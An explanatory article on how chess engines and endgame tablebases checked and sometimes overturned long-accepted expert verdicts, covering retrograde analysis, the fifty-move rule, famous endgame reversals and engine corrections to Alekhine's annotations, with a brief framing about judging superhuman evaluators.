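# How engine analysis overturned expert judgments in chess, and what it teaches about overseeing superhuman evaluators

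## What do chess engines and endgame tables say about a position?

For more than a century, chess players have learned from annotated games, in which a commentator judges the moves and shows what could have been played instead. The commentators were usually masters, the most influential of them world champions, and they worked by hand at a board. Endgame manuals, which teach the phase of the game when few pieces remain, were written the same way. A reader who doubted a verdict could analyse the position alone or ask a stronger player, but most did neither, and later books repeated verdicts because of the reputation of the players who had made them.

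Chess engines and tablebases made it possible to check expert judgments independently. An engine searches possible moves and scores the resulting positions. The best engines are far stronger than any human, though they still make mistakes. A tablebase gives the exact result of every position with a given small set of pieces. Players and researchers have since used both to check the old books and overturned some verdicts that had been accepted for generations. Chess became one of the first fields in which people had to decide what to make of judgments from a machine they could not match. People who supervise advanced AI systems now face the same problem.

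### Moves and marks

Letters a to h name the columns from White's left to right, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows, counting from White's side. White's king starts on e1 and Black's on e8. A move is written as the piece's letter (K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight, none for a pawn) followed by the square where it lands, as in Nf3 or e4. An x marks a capture, + a check, # checkmate and O-O castling, while e8=Q means that a pawn has reached e8 and become a queen. *Zugwise* (Trippen, 2026), a paper on reading handwritten scoresheets, explains that one move number covers White's move and Black's reply, and that a single player's move is called a ply. Three dots after the number show that Black is moving, so 66...Bh1!! means that Black's bishop goes to h1 on move 66. The two exclamation marks show that the annotator admires the move greatly.

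An annotator adds "!" to a move to praise it and "?" to condemn it, and doubles the mark for emphasis. The annotator also uses words such as "winning", "equal" or "slightly better" to judge the position as a whole. Understanding what these judgments mean requires the idea of a true value.

### The true value

Chess is a finite game for two players with opposite interests, no hidden information and no element of chance. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a study that tests neural networks on small games and chess endings, lists the same properties for its games. These properties guarantee that every position has a true value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly, either a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Every line of play eventually ends in a result. Before the last move, the player to move picks the best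 result available, and that result is the position's value. Working backwards from there, the value of each earlier position is the best value the player to move can reach, all the way back to the start.

Write +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, always from the viewpoint of the player to move. Then

v(position) = the largest value of −v(next position), over all legal moves.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. A correct move keeps the value the same, a mistake lowers it, and no move can raise it. This is why Lichess, a free chess server run by a charity, says in its guide to accuracy scores that "good moves don't exist" from an engine's standpoint.

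Read strictly, "?" means that a move turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. "Winning" means that the position's true value is a win. "!" means that the move preserves the value and also that it was hard to find or that the alternatives fail. A machine can test whether a move preserves the value, but how hard it is to find depends on the human player. "Slightly better" doesn't correspond to any of the three possible results, and annotators who wrote it were estimating how a game between humans would go. Many annotators also used "?" in this practical sense, to mean that a move made the player's task harder. Some old verdicts are therefore hard to refute because they were never exact claims.

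### How an engine reaches its score

Nobody can follow every line from the opening position to the end of the game. An engine using minimax search follows lines for some distance, estimates a score for each position where it stops, and works back from those scores by the rule above. Suppose White has two moves. The first lets Black choose between positions scored +0.10 and +0.30, and the second lets Black choose between positions scored +0.50 and −2.00. Black will pick the lower score in each case, so White's moves are worth +0.10 and −2.00, and White plays the first. The engine then repeats the search one ply deeper at a time, for as long as the user lets it run.

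Chess has too many lines for an engine to search them all. There are 20 legal moves at the start and usually more later. Even at millions of positions a second, a full search reaches a depth of only eight or perhaps ten plies, according to the developers of Stockfish, the strongest engine in current use. A mate in five already takes nine. Alpha-beta search reduces the work without changing the result. Once the engine has found a move for White worth +0.10, it can reject another move as soon as it finds one reply that makes that move worth −2.00, and skip the remaining replies. Stockfish also prunes moves that look poor, searches others to a reduced depth, and extends lines that look important, such as those with checks. At high depths the developers measured an average of about 1.5 moves per ply in Stockfish 15.1. Fifty plies at that rate come to roughly 640 million positions; at 30 moves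 per ply the count would have 74 digits. Because this selection is fallible, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short mate that a plain search would have found sooner.

A chess engine has to estimate how good the position is at the end of each line it calculates. Until 2020, Stockfish did this with a formula that programmers had written by hand, with values for the pieces and corrections for factors such as king safety. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that training tunes until its outputs match target scores. The network takes less than a microsecond per position on an ordinary processor. The Stockfish team removed the hand-written formula in version 16.1, released in February 2024. The current network learned from hundreds of billions of positions, according to the Stockfish 19 release notes, and the target scores came from Leela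 Chess Zero, a rival engine that runs a larger network on graphics processors. People who want to learn from a score can therefore no longer find the reasons for it in the code.

### What +0.30 and +3.00 mean

Engines report their evaluation in pawns, with positive numbers favoring White. The unit once meant an advantage as large as an extra pawn. Stockfish now ties it to results. At +1.00, White wins half the games Stockfish plays against itself, and at 0.00 nearly every game ends in a draw.

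The developers refit the scale as the engine improves. A change note of 1 September 2026, which NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reprints, used 109 million positions from about two million games, and turned what had been 0.78 into 1.00. Scores in an older book or article therefore do not compare directly with new ones. With about three quarters of the material still on the board, the fitted curve is close to

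chance that White wins = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − e) / 0.2)),

where e is the score in pawns. At +0.30 this gives 3%, with nearly all the other games drawn; at +3.00 it gives almost 100%.

Humans convert less reliably. Lichess fitted a flatter curve to games between players rated 2300 on its site, who are strong amateurs. (Ratings on the Elo scale predict scores from differences: a lead of 200 points predicts about 76% of the points. Grandmasters, holders of the highest title, mostly stand near 2500 or above.) The Lichess curve gives an expected result, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

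expected result = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × c)),

with c in hundredths of a pawn. For +1.00, c is 100, the exponential comes to 0.692, and the expected result is 1/1.692, or 59%. The blogger jk_182, in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, suspected that this undersells professionals. Using a set of about 4,500 recent classical games, and keeping only those between closely matched players at grandmaster level, he found that a constant roughly twice as large fitted better.

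| Evaluation | Stockfish against itself: White wins | Strong amateurs: expected result | Grandmasters: expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | under 1% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.30 | 3% | 53% | 56% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 59% | 68% |
| +3.00 | almost 100% | 75% | 91% |

The last figure for grandmasters is somewhat too high, since jk_182's curve overshoots at large advantages. The columns give two readings of the same score, one for the position's true value and one for the chances against a human opponent. At +0.30 the true value is very probably a draw, but White has slightly better prospects against a human, so "slightly better" and "drawn" can both be fair descriptions. A fall from +0.30 to 0.00 is therefore not evidence that anybody threw away a result. Scores around +1.00 leave the true value uncertain, because the engine's own chance of winning climbs from 12% to 88% between about +0.60 and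 +1.40.

Stockfish attaches no "!" or "?" to moves. Websites add those labels afterwards, by rules of their own, from the drop in the score.

### Building a table backwards from checkmate

A tablebase has no such region of doubt, because it contains no estimates. Programs build tablebases by retrograde analysis, and the ending of king and queen against king is small enough to show the method. Rotating and reflecting the board leaves ten distinct squares for the lone king. With at most 60 squares for the other king and 62 for the queen, there are at most 37,200 arrangements, each with White or Black to move. The program then works as follows.

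1. It marks every position in which Black is to move and already checkmated. One has White's king on c6, the queen on d7 and Black's king on d8. Another has the queen on b7 and Black's king on b8.
2. It takes back one White move from each of these. With White's king on c6, the queen on h7 and Black's king on d8, White plays Qd7#. With Black's king on b8 instead, White plays Qb7#. Both positions get the label "White wins in one ply".
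3. It looks for positions with Black to move in which every legal move leads to a position with that label. Put Black's king on c8, with White's pieces still on c6 and h7. Black can play only Kb8 or Kd8, and both lose at once, so this position gets the label "Black loses in two plies".
4. It takes back another White move. With White's king on c5, the move Kc6 reaches the position just described: "White wins in three plies".
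5. It repeats the last two steps until a pass adds no new labels. Whatever remains unlabelled is a draw.

In this procedure, a position with White to move counts as won if at least one move wins, while a position with Black to move counts as lost only if every move loses. Building the table for an ending requires the tables with fewer pieces first, because captures lead into them. An ending with a pawn also requires the tables for each piece the pawn might become.

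An endgame table's verdict is exact because every label rests on a complete chain of moves down to checkmate. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, says that the computation goes through "without heuristic approximation" and that the correct moves often look artificial to a player. Programs can still contain bugs, so the builders run a consistency check, which looks for labels that cannot both be right. For example, if a position is labelled "three plies" but no move from it reaches a position labelled "two plies", one of the labels is wrong. A table that passes at every position can be wrong only if the program has an error in the rules of chess. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* also compares its tables, which were written from scratch, with an independent count of the positions and the longest distance to mate in a 1970 thesis.

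Endgame tables are exact only under the rules their builders assumed. They leave out castling, which is rarely still possible with so few pieces. The fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, matters more. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof reports that in the longest seven-piece win without the fifty-move rule, the defender holds out for 1,034 plies before White makes a winning capture. In a tournament, where the rule applies, that position is a draw.

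Engines can consult endgame tables during their search. When Stockfish finds a forced route into a position that the tables list as won, it displays a score near 200 pawns. A score of 199.50 means that the route is 25 moves long.

### Seven pieces, and some of eight

The seven-piece tables (kings included) cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions. The free version, Syzygy, stores them in 18.4 terabytes, about a third of a bit per position. Bojun Guo generated it with Ronald de Man's software over five months of 2018, using two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

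With eight pieces there are about 38 quadrillion positions, ninety times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set of eight-piece tables that the site has offered since February 2026. They cover positions in which at least one white and one black pawn face each other on the same column, so that neither can promote until something is captured. This restriction avoids most of the computation. Solving rook and three pawns against rook and pawn in full requires first solving 175 other eight-piece endings that promotions could produce. With a facing pair, fewer of these are needed, and captures lead to the seven-piece tables, which are already complete. The partial set takes up 63 tebibytes and holds only 1.3% of eight-piece positions, but it includes about half of those that occur in real games, where such a pair usually survives from the opening.

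According to the same article, the full set is "not on the horizon". Kryukov (2026), in *Tablebase suggestion*, counted 87 trillion positions in the largest single ending, rook, bishop, knight and pawn against bishop and knight. In the same discussion, syzygy (2026) calculated that the largest tables without pawns would need 37.2 terabytes of working memory at one byte per position. Koistinen (2026), in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, guessed that computing White's wins alone would take three years with 150 large hard drives, but another programmer replied that the assumed speed was far too optimistic.

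### Half a century of checking power

| Year | Development |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Thomas Ströhlein's thesis solves several endings with three and four pieces |
| 1977 | Ken Thompson's table for queen against rook plays a match against grandmaster Walter Browne |
| 1997 | IBM's Deep Blue, with tables for five pieces and some for six, beats world champion Garry Kasparov |
| 2005 | Six-piece tables complete |
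| 2006–2008 | The engine Rybka leads the rating lists and passes 3200 on the Swedish one |
| 2008 | First version of Stockfish |
| 2017 | DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself, beats Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses |
| 2018 | Free seven-piece tables complete |
| 2020 | Stockfish adopts a neural network |
| 2026 | Partial eight-piece tables; Stockfish 19 |

Stockfish 19 was released on 5 September 2026 and was up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 in its developers' tests. In April, its predecessor beat the engine Reckless in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship. This was Stockfish's 19th title, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The score was 59–41, according to the thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, where Blass (2026) compared it with earlier finals.

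One rating list puts Stockfish near 3650 and another above 3900, but neither number is comparable to a human rating. To rate Stockfish on the human scale, a human would have to play it long enough to collect a few draws and wins. Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, labels his figures "Celo", for computer Elo, to prevent confusion with human ratings. He also starts his test games from openings that favour White, since top engines draw almost every game from a balanced start. Under those conditions, Stockfish 16, released in 2023, scored 36.9% against Stockfish 19 over 3,000 games. The draws from balanced starts suggest that the opening position is a draw with perfect play, although nobody has proved it.

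The reliability of an engine check therefore depends partly on when it was run. An author who tested a classic book with Rybka in 2008 had a much weaker engine than a reader with a laptop has today. Even among recent versions, Stockfish 17 reaches about the same quality of analysis as Stockfish 14 in a sixth of the time.

### What there is to overturn

In a hypothetical game, White retreats a knight on move 24 and later loses. An annotator writes "24.Nf1?", says that 24.Rd7 would have won, gives six more moves as proof, and draws the lesson that a rook belongs on the seventh row.

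The question mark judges a move that was actually played. A tablebase can overturn that judgment by showing that the position had the same true value before and after the retreat, and an engine can provide strong evidence of this, though not proof. The line beginning 24.Rd7 is a note variation, which exists only in the annotations. It fails if the annotator missed one adequate defence for Black anywhere in those six moves, and no opponent ever had a reason to look for one during a game. If the line fails, the question mark loses its stated justification but may still be right, since White may have had some other win on move 24.

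The lesson about rooks is a general principle meant to hold most of the time, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. Evidence against it has to come from many positions, or from stronger players who disregard it and keep winning, as AlphaZero did with some of the old rules. In the endings that the tables cover, one can check every position and count how often the principle holds.

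## Which accepted endgame verdicts did exhaustive tables reverse?

The best-known reversal concerns a five-piece ending, king and two bishops against king and knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published *Chess Studies*, a collection of endgame positions. One diagram showed how the side with the knight could defend by putting the knight on the square diagonally next to a corner, such as b7, and keeping the king beside it. Kling and Horwitz wrote that the bishops usually win, but not against this set-up. They printed no analysis to support the claim.

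For the next 132 years every authority agreed with them, according to the article *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983) in the endgame magazine *EG*. The magazine's editor, John Roycroft, had come close to refuting the verdict. In a 1972 book he showed that the bishops can force the knight out of its corner. But it seemed to him that the defender could then run to another corner and set up the same position there.

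The bishops can force the knight out because a player isn't allowed to pass. Suppose it is Black's move, with Black's king on c7 and knight on b7, and White's king on d5 and bishops on a7 and g4. The bishop on a7 covers b6 and b8, the other bishop covers c8 and d7, and White's king covers c6 and d6. Black can only move the knight or play Kd8, which leaves the knight unguarded. Players call this zugzwang because Black would be fine if he could pass, but every legal move damages his position.

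Ken Thompson had already used his table for queen against rook to play Walter Browne. In 1983 he asked Roycroft which five-piece ending to solve next, and Roycroft chose two bishops against knight. On 30 July, Thompson's computer, Belle, showed that the Kling and Horwitz position is a win for the bishops. So is the ending in general, apart from exceptional positions where the defender can force a quick draw.

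The longest win takes 66 moves, counted to the capture of the knight. EG at first allowed that the figure might be 67, but 66 has stood. One of White's bishops starts stuck in a corner, and White's king needs 11 or 12 moves to free it. Somewhere between moves 21 and 27 Black reaches the Kling and Horwitz position, and White forces him out of it much as Roycroft had shown in 1972. Roycroft could find the next 23 or so moves in no book, and he described them as having "excruciating slowness and mystery". Black repeatedly seems about to break free or to rebuild the defence in some corner, but fails each time. In the last dozen moves he loses the knight, whether it stays near the king or moves away.

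Roycroft was right that the position wasn't a fortress, a set-up that the stronger side cannot break. He guessed wrong about whether the knight could get back into one, a question that required a computer to settle. He warned his readers against blindly trusting computers in unexplored territory, but he found the demonstration convincing and later tried to learn the win from the table himself.

Kling and Horwitz were also partly right. The bishops win in most cases, as players knew, and the error concerned only what happens when the defender reaches the corner defence. In the 17th game of the 1961 world championship match, Mikhail Botvinnik had a knight against Mikhail Tal's two bishops and resigned seven moves after the ending began, without reaching that defence.

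Textbooks were slow to reflect the result. Reuben Fine wrote in *Basic Chess Endings* (1941), a standard manual for decades, that without pawns a player must generally be at least a rook ahead to win. Two bishops against a knight is a smaller advantage, yet the revised edition of 2003 still printed Fine's rule, twenty years after Thompson's table.

### The fifty-move rule

A win that takes 66 moves to reach a capture was too long for tournament chess, where the fifty-move rule lets the defender claim a draw first. The Spanish priest Ruy López introduced the rule in a 1561 book, and it stops people from playing on indefinitely in positions that nobody can win. *The Saving 75-move rule* (Hashemi, 2023), a history written for tournament arbiters, mentions that others proposed limits of 24 and 60 moves.

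Players once believed that fifty moves were enough for every winnable ending. Early in the twentieth century, analysts working by hand found exceptions, including rook and bishop against rook, and two knights against a pawn. The international chess federation, FIDE, therefore began to allow extra moves long before any tablebase existed. Its 1928 rules allowed twice as many moves as analysts thought an ending needed. For rook and bishop against rook, they thought the longest win took 66 moves, so the limit was 132. Tablebases later showed that the longest win takes 59. In 1952 FIDE set the limit at 100 moves for such endings, provided that the players agreed on the exceptions before the game, and in 1984 it listed the endings in the rule.

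Thompson's tables then made the list longer and the allowance shorter. The laws published in 1989 gave 75 moves to six endings:

- rook and bishop against rook
- two knights against a pawn
- queen and a pawn one step from promotion against queen
- queen against two knights
- queen against two bishops
- two bishops against a knight

The longest win with two bishops against a knight takes 66 moves, and the longest with queen against two bishops takes 71, so 75 moves were enough for both. Players had also believed that queen against two bishops was a draw.

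FIDE dropped the exceptions in 1992 and returned to fifty moves for every position, though Hashemi notes that one printing of that year's laws still has the older wording about exceptions announced in advance. By 2001 at the latest, the laws set a fifty-move limit with no exceptions.

One likely reason is that the tables had already turned up a win too long for any practical allowance. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found that rook and bishop can beat two knights, but that the win may take 223 moves. Each new table could also have added another ending to the list. The other likely reason is that FIDE would have been lengthening games for wins that almost nobody could carry out. Hashemi writes that many of Thompson's long wins consisted of "seemingly random moves that defied human comprehension", in positions that would hardly ever arise in a game.

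Whether a table has reversed a verdict therefore depends on the rules. Two bishops beat a knight if there is no fifty-move rule, but under that rule the defender can claim a draw in the 66-move position. The win from the Kling and Horwitz position takes roughly 40 to 45 moves, so it fits within the limit if the last capture was recent and White plays almost perfectly. In correspondence chess, the federation lets players claim a win from the seven-piece tables even if the win would take more than fifty moves.

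### Rook and pawn against bishop and pawn

Experts also misjudged one of the endings on FIDE's 1984 list, this time by overrating the stronger side's chances. White has a rook and a pawn on a2, and Black has a dark-squared bishop and a pawn on a3, so the pawns block each other. In 1948 the French endgame writer André Chéron showed how White could win by reaching certain target positions, and his work implied that White always wins. *Rook versus Bishop* (2013), by the grandmaster and endgame specialist Karsten Müller and the endgame-table researcher Guy Haworth, reports that the Russian trainer Mark Dvoretsky still thought so in his 2003 endgame manual.

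The ending first appeared in a serious game in 1979, when Jan Timman met Dragoljub Velimirović in a qualifying tournament for the world championship. Timman reached it with a capture on move 64, which gave him until move 114 to make another capture or deliver mate. Officials could then adjourn long games, and players could analyse before resuming. Timman and his assistant, Ulf Andersson, used the breaks to study and improve Chéron's winning method. Velimirović, who also knew Chéron's analysis, resigned on move 103.

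The tables show that the position was a draw from move 64 until move 68, when Velimirović moved his king to f8. Any of six bishop moves would have held the draw. White then needed 36 moves to force a capture. Both players were remarkably accurate over the next 35 moves, with neither losing more than nine moves of progress or resistance in total.

With White to move, 81% of all positions in this ending are wins, but that figure overstates White's chances because it includes positions in which he can simply capture a piece or pawn. With Black to move, White wins 39%. When neither side has a pawn, rook against bishop is normally a draw, and the side with the bishop loses only 3% of the positions in which it is to move. The blocked pawns help White a great deal, but Black's king has safe areas where White cannot reach Chéron's target positions. Timman had mapped these areas correctly by 1981,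 six years before any table covered the ending.

Earlier analysis had also suggested that some wins in this endgame needed more than fifty moves. Hashemi reports that Timman and Andersson reduced the number to just under fifty, but Müller and Haworth give a position that takes 55, so the earlier analysis was right.

This was also the first six-piece ending for which anyone computed a table, in 1987. The following year, a reader pointed out a few errors in rare positions. They didn't affect the Timman game, but a table should be called exact only after people have checked it.

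In a second case mentioned by Müller and Haworth, experts assumed that a queen with pawns on the g- and h-columns would beat a lone queen, since two extra pawns are normally enough to win. But the English grandmaster John Nunn reported in 2005 that the usual result is a draw if the defending king is well placed.

With other pawn positions, rook against bishop produced errors in the opposite direction. In a position that the mathematician Noam Elkies solved in 1993, White has a rook and a pawn on g5, and Black has a bishop and a pawn on h7. The accepted verdict was a draw. But after 1.Rb3 Bd6 2.Kg4, White can bring the king to f6, bring it to h6, or push the pawn to g6 at a good moment, and Black can't stop all three plans. Elkies needed a computer to establish this because the rook first has to take squares away from the bishop until the bishop can no longer guard everything at once. Players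 call this domination, and it often takes dozens of moves in which nothing visibly changes.

### The fortress in Tiviakov–Korsunsky

In the paper's most instructive reversal, Müller had to overturn his own verdict on an ending that Sergei Tiviakov and Korsunsky reached in 1989. White had a rook and pawns on a3 and b2 against Black's dark-squared bishop and pawns on a6 and b5. Theory held that Black had a fortress, and Müller had said so in print many times, most recently in 2007.

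White's well-known plan was to win Black's pawns by getting his king to c6. Black can stop this by keeping his king on b6 or b7 and his bishop where it helps hold White's king back. Tiviakov did get his king to c6 and won, but that looked like the result of poor defence.

Suppose that White plays accurately and reaches this position:

- White: king d5, rook f4, pawns a3 and b2
- Black: king b6, bishop g1, pawns a6 and b5

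Black's king covers c5 and c6, and the bishop also covers c5. White plays 53.a4!!, offering to exchange a pair of pawns. After 53...bxa4 54.Rxa4, White has one pawn left, on b2, and Black has one on a6.

White exchanges pawns here and keeps the pieces on, although the usual rule of thumb is for the stronger side to exchange pieces and keep pawns. The rule makes sense because if Black can now get rid of the last white pawn, even by giving up his own, he reaches rook against bishop without pawns, which is usually a draw. An analyst looking for winning tries would therefore have had little reason to start with this one.

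It wins because, after the exchange, White no longer needs to break through to c6. He can use his rook and king to dominate the bishop across the whole board, while Black's king is tied to the pawn on a6. One line of best play begins 54...Bf2 55.Rf4 Bg1 56.Rf6+ Kb7. The rook then chases the bishop from f1 and f3, while White's king goes from d5 to d6, to e6 and, on move 62, to f5. The king leaves both remaining pawns and goes to the far side of the board to take squares from the bishop, then returns later. White's pawn first moves on move 98, and the rook takes Black's last pawn on move 104, fifty moves after the exchange. White can force a capture or pawn move within 41 moves, so the fifty-move rule doesn't save Black.

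The position has eight pieces before the exchange, too many for the tables of the time. The exchange leaves six, which the tables could judge exactly, but someone had to think of a4 first. Jonathan Hawkins did, and published the idea in a training book in 2012. Engines of that period didn't find the win by themselves.

Calling a position a fortress means claiming that nothing the stronger side can try will work. Analysts usually test this by trying the plans they know. In this position they tested the king's route to c6 thoroughly and were right that Black could block it, but the verdict was false because a plan nobody had considered worked. Kling and Horwitz's verdict was open to the same objection. A claimed win is easier to examine because it comes with moves that a sceptic can try to refute.

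### Seven and eight pieces

The later tables have mostly corrected verdicts on individual positions. Chess Mail's *Passed pawn races in rook endgames* used the seven-piece tables to check examples of rook and two pawns against rook and pawn in a standard manual by Yuri Averbakh and Nikolai Kopayev. The first few contained no errors. The next was a game that Sergey Smagin drew with David Bronstein in 1982, in which White had pawns on g4 and h5 and was racing a black pawn on b3.

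According to the manual, Smagin threw away the win on move 73 and should have played 73.Rh1. The tables show that he had already thrown it away with 72.Kg3, to which 72...b2! was the only saving reply. The recommended 73.Rh1, which Bronstein never faced in the game, doesn't win. In the manual's line, Black makes a mistake with 73...Kb3, and White wins by 74.h6! Rxh6 75.Rxh6 b1=Q 76.Rb6+, checking along the b-file and then capturing the new queen. Black can instead keep his king on a4, where Rb6 is not check, and wait with 73...Rh7 or 73...Rh6.

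The partial eight-piece tables that Lichess offers have produced similar corrections to famous games. Tigran Petrosian drew with Viktor Korchnoi in 1976 from a position that was a win for White, though difficult to play even with an engine's help. In Peter Leko's 2000 game against Alexander Beliavsky, Black had a bishop of the colour that normally secures a draw, but the tables show that White could have won. The same method can settle some nine-piece positions if two pairs of pawns face each other. In one such position, from Magnus Carlsen's 2012 game against Levon Aronian, White was winning, and both players and a commentator missed things. In another, Michael Adams had a win against Hannes Stefansson in 2023, but the game ended in a draw.

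These are missed wins in particular games, and none overturns the verdict on a whole type of ending. Leko–Beliavsky comes closest, but it shows an exception to a rule of thumb that still holds in normal cases. It may be too early to expect more, because the eight-piece tables are new and few people have checked the manuals against them.

### What survived

Müller and Haworth present their reversals as exceptions. They write that endgame theory is stable compared with opening theory, and that tables have very seldom overturned the verdict on a major cornerstone position, a basic position on which the analysis of others depends. They give no count, but their claim carries some weight because the surprises were their subject and they had every reason to emphasise them. They also use the tables as a benchmark for human play and find that the top players handle endings remarkably well.

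Exhaustive tables have confirmed some old verdicts. In 1847 the English master Howard Staunton judged that two bishops and a knight normally beat a rook, while one bishop and two knights normally draw against it. Kling and Horwitz agreed about the second ending in 1851. The tables support both judgments, although the win with two bishops and a knight can take 68 moves, more than anybody could have worked out in full by hand. The eight-piece tables also confirm that 66...Bh1!! was the only drawing move in the ninth game of the 1984 match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Analysts had needed about thirty years to show this convincingly.

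Verdicts on composed positions held up less well than those on basic ones. *Chess endgame knowledge advances* (Haworth, 2010) reports that a table check found errors in about 3,000 endgame studies, roughly half of which were already known. Composers look for positions in which a single surprising line works, so one overlooked defence is enough to ruin a study, whereas generations of players have tested both sides of the basic positions.

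In other cases the accepted verdict was right but the explanation for it was incomplete. In 2011, Vasyl Ivanchuk defended a common type of ending with a bishop and two pawns against Boris Gelfand's rook and two pawns. FinalGen, a program that solves endings in which each side has just one piece besides king and pawns, confirmed that the position was a draw, as theory held. Players had thought Black could hold it by keeping his bishop on the a1-h8 diagonal and waiting. But at one point that loses, and Black can draw only by leaving the diagonal with 70...Be1, which Ivanchuk found during the game.

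## What did engines find wrong in famous annotated games?

Most famous games end with far too many pieces on the board for a tablebase, so readers need an engine to check the notes.

Much of the checking focused on a few books, because generations of players had learned from them. Alexander Alekhine, who became world champion in 1927, annotated his own games in *My Best Games of Chess* and wrote the book of the 1924 New York tournament. Bobby Fischer published *My 60 Memorable Games* in 1969, three years before he became champion, and included a draw with Botvinnik that the two men kept disputing in print. Garry Kasparov re-examined the earlier champions' games in *My Great Predecessors*, a series that began in 2003.

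These annotators were among the strongest players of their time, and they backed their verdicts with long variations, which look like proof to a reader who can't find the error. They also had a reputation for honesty. Fischer included three of his losses, and grandmaster Andy Soltis wrote in a foreword to the New York book that Alekhine was "ruthlessly objective" about his own mistakes. Kasparov also had engines to help him. Winter (2003) noted in *Kasparov and his Predecessors* that one magazine called the first volume a masterpiece well before it went on sale, and that grandmaster Matthew Sadler called it "fantastic" in another.

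### How Kingston checked Alekhine

In *Analytical Corrections, Additions and Enhancements for My Best Games of Chess 1908-1937*, the chess writer Taylor Kingston describes how the conversion of Alekhine's book to modern notation led to a check of its notes. Rybka 3, an engine from 2008, was running in the background during the conversion, and Kingston compared its scores with Alekhine's notes. For the New York book, covered in *Analytical Corrections, Additions and Enhancements*, he let the same engine analyse each position until he stopped it.

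Kingston mostly skipped the openings and ignored differences of about half a pawn on Rybka's scores, which used the old scale where +1.00 meant an extra pawn. He listed a note if Alekhine had missed an important tactic, overlooked a move that would have turned a loss into a draw or a win, praised a bad move, condemned a good one or misjudged a position. He also listed some cases where Alekhine made no real mistake but Rybka found something much stronger or more interesting.

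Engines of that period were least reliable in endgames, where they could show a large advantage in a drawn position. Kingston consulted Stephen Dowd, a composer of endgame studies, on endgames. He also looked up positions with six or fewer pieces in a tablebase for the New York book. He warned that he had not examined every variation and that Rybka could miss things beyond its search depth, so his lists omit some errors and may contain a few new ones.

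Kingston also had to decide what Alekhine had meant to write. One note contained the move 19...Re4, which loses in at least ten ways. Kingston assumed it was a misprint for 19...Be4, to which the note's next move is the best reply, and didn't count it against Alekhine.

Some of the real errors are surprisingly simple. In a note to Yates–Alekhine from New York, White's queen on d5 and bishop on b3 threaten mate on f7. Alekhine expected Black to repeat moves and called this "an immediate drawing line". But Black can push a pawn from c5 to c4, which blocks the bishop's diagonal and traps the bishop, an elementary trick known as the Noah's Ark Trap. In a note to Edward Lasker–Efim Bogoljubow, Alekhine recommended that Black capture a rook, but this lets White force mate in a few moves.

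In other notes Alekhine misjudged the outcome. He thought an ending in the notes to Marshall–Réti favoured Black, but White can draw by moving his king back and forth between b5 and a5. Four of the New York games contained wins that a player had missed, and Alekhine played in three of them. Kingston leaves open whether Alekhine overlooked or suppressed the chances that Savielly Tartakower and Edward Lasker had against him.

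The worst game in *My Best Games of Chess* is one Alekhine played by correspondence at twelve. He gave 26.Rh5 an exclamation mark, but it loses to a knight move that neither player found, while 26.Re5 would have drawn. Kingston suspects that Alekhine also wrote the notes as a child, since as an adult he would hardly have made so many tactical mistakes.

Elsewhere, Rybka's scores supported the moves and some very difficult variations in the notes. Kingston found that Alekhine's judgment held up much more often than not, and that most of his mistakes were in the variations he gave in his notes.

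### Spielmann–Alekhine, 1912

Rudolf Spielmann resigned this game after Alekhine's 27th move, 27...Bb4. In his notes Alekhine explained why he had not given check with the knight first. After 27...Ne2+ 28.Kg2 Rf2+ 29.Kh1 Bb4 30.Rxg7, he wrote, Black would have to accept a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. The position would be:

- White: king h1, rook g7, bishops g5 and h7, pawns a2, b5, e6, g4 and h3
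- Black: king e8, rooks a8 and f2, bishop b4, knight e2, pawns a7, b7, c7 and e3

Black wins with 30...Rf1+. If White's king goes to h2, 31...Bd6+ leads to mate. If it goes to g2, Black plays 31...Nf4+. If White then takes the rook, 32...e2+ follows and the pawn promotes. If White takes the knight instead, Black recaptures with the rook and the same pawn decides the game. The refutation takes only a few moves, and a club player can verify it without an engine.

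Keene (1998), in *We must think again*, had already published this correction a decade before Rybka 3 appeared. He also reported that 25...Ne7 wins two moves earlier, where Alekhine had claimed that 25...Nf4 was the only winning move. Neither correction affects the moves Alekhine played, and Kingston still considers 27...Bb4 the best move in the position. But Alekhine's notes gave the impression that Black had to find a series of only moves, when he had several ways to win.

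Keene thought computers now let analysts be certain of "100 per cent accuracy". This was much too optimistic for 1998, as another of Alekhine's games soon showed.

### Mieses–Alekhine, 1913

At Scheveningen in 1913, Alekhine gave up his queen on move 11 for a rook, a knight and a pawn. Jacques Mieses lost in 33 moves, and the game became one of the best-known examples of a positional queen sacrifice, in which a player relies on active pieces because no forced win is in sight. After 21...Ne5, attacking White's queen, the position was:

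- White: king b1, queen f3, rook c1, bishop e3, knight f4, pawns b2, c2, f2, g4 and h2
- Black: king g8, rooks d8 and e8, bishop f6, knights b4 and e5, pawns a7, b7, c7, f7, g6 and h7

Mieses retreated with 22.Qe2. He could have taken a pawn with 22.Qxb7, but Alekhine rejected this on principle because it opens the b-file toward White's own king. Black then plays a rook to b8 with gain of time, and the rook and the bishop on f6 both aim at b2.

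The principle is sensible, but here it gave the wrong answer. In *My Great Predecessors* Kasparov continued 22...Rb8 23.Qg2 Nc4 24.c3, attacking the knight on b4. If Black takes on b2, White takes the knight and the attack is over. Black does better to sacrifice the knight with 24...Na2, but after 25.Kxa2 Rxb2+ 26.Ka1, Kingston later found only a draw by repetition for Black. The German grandmaster Robert Hübner had already concluded in 1997 that White could safely take the pawn.

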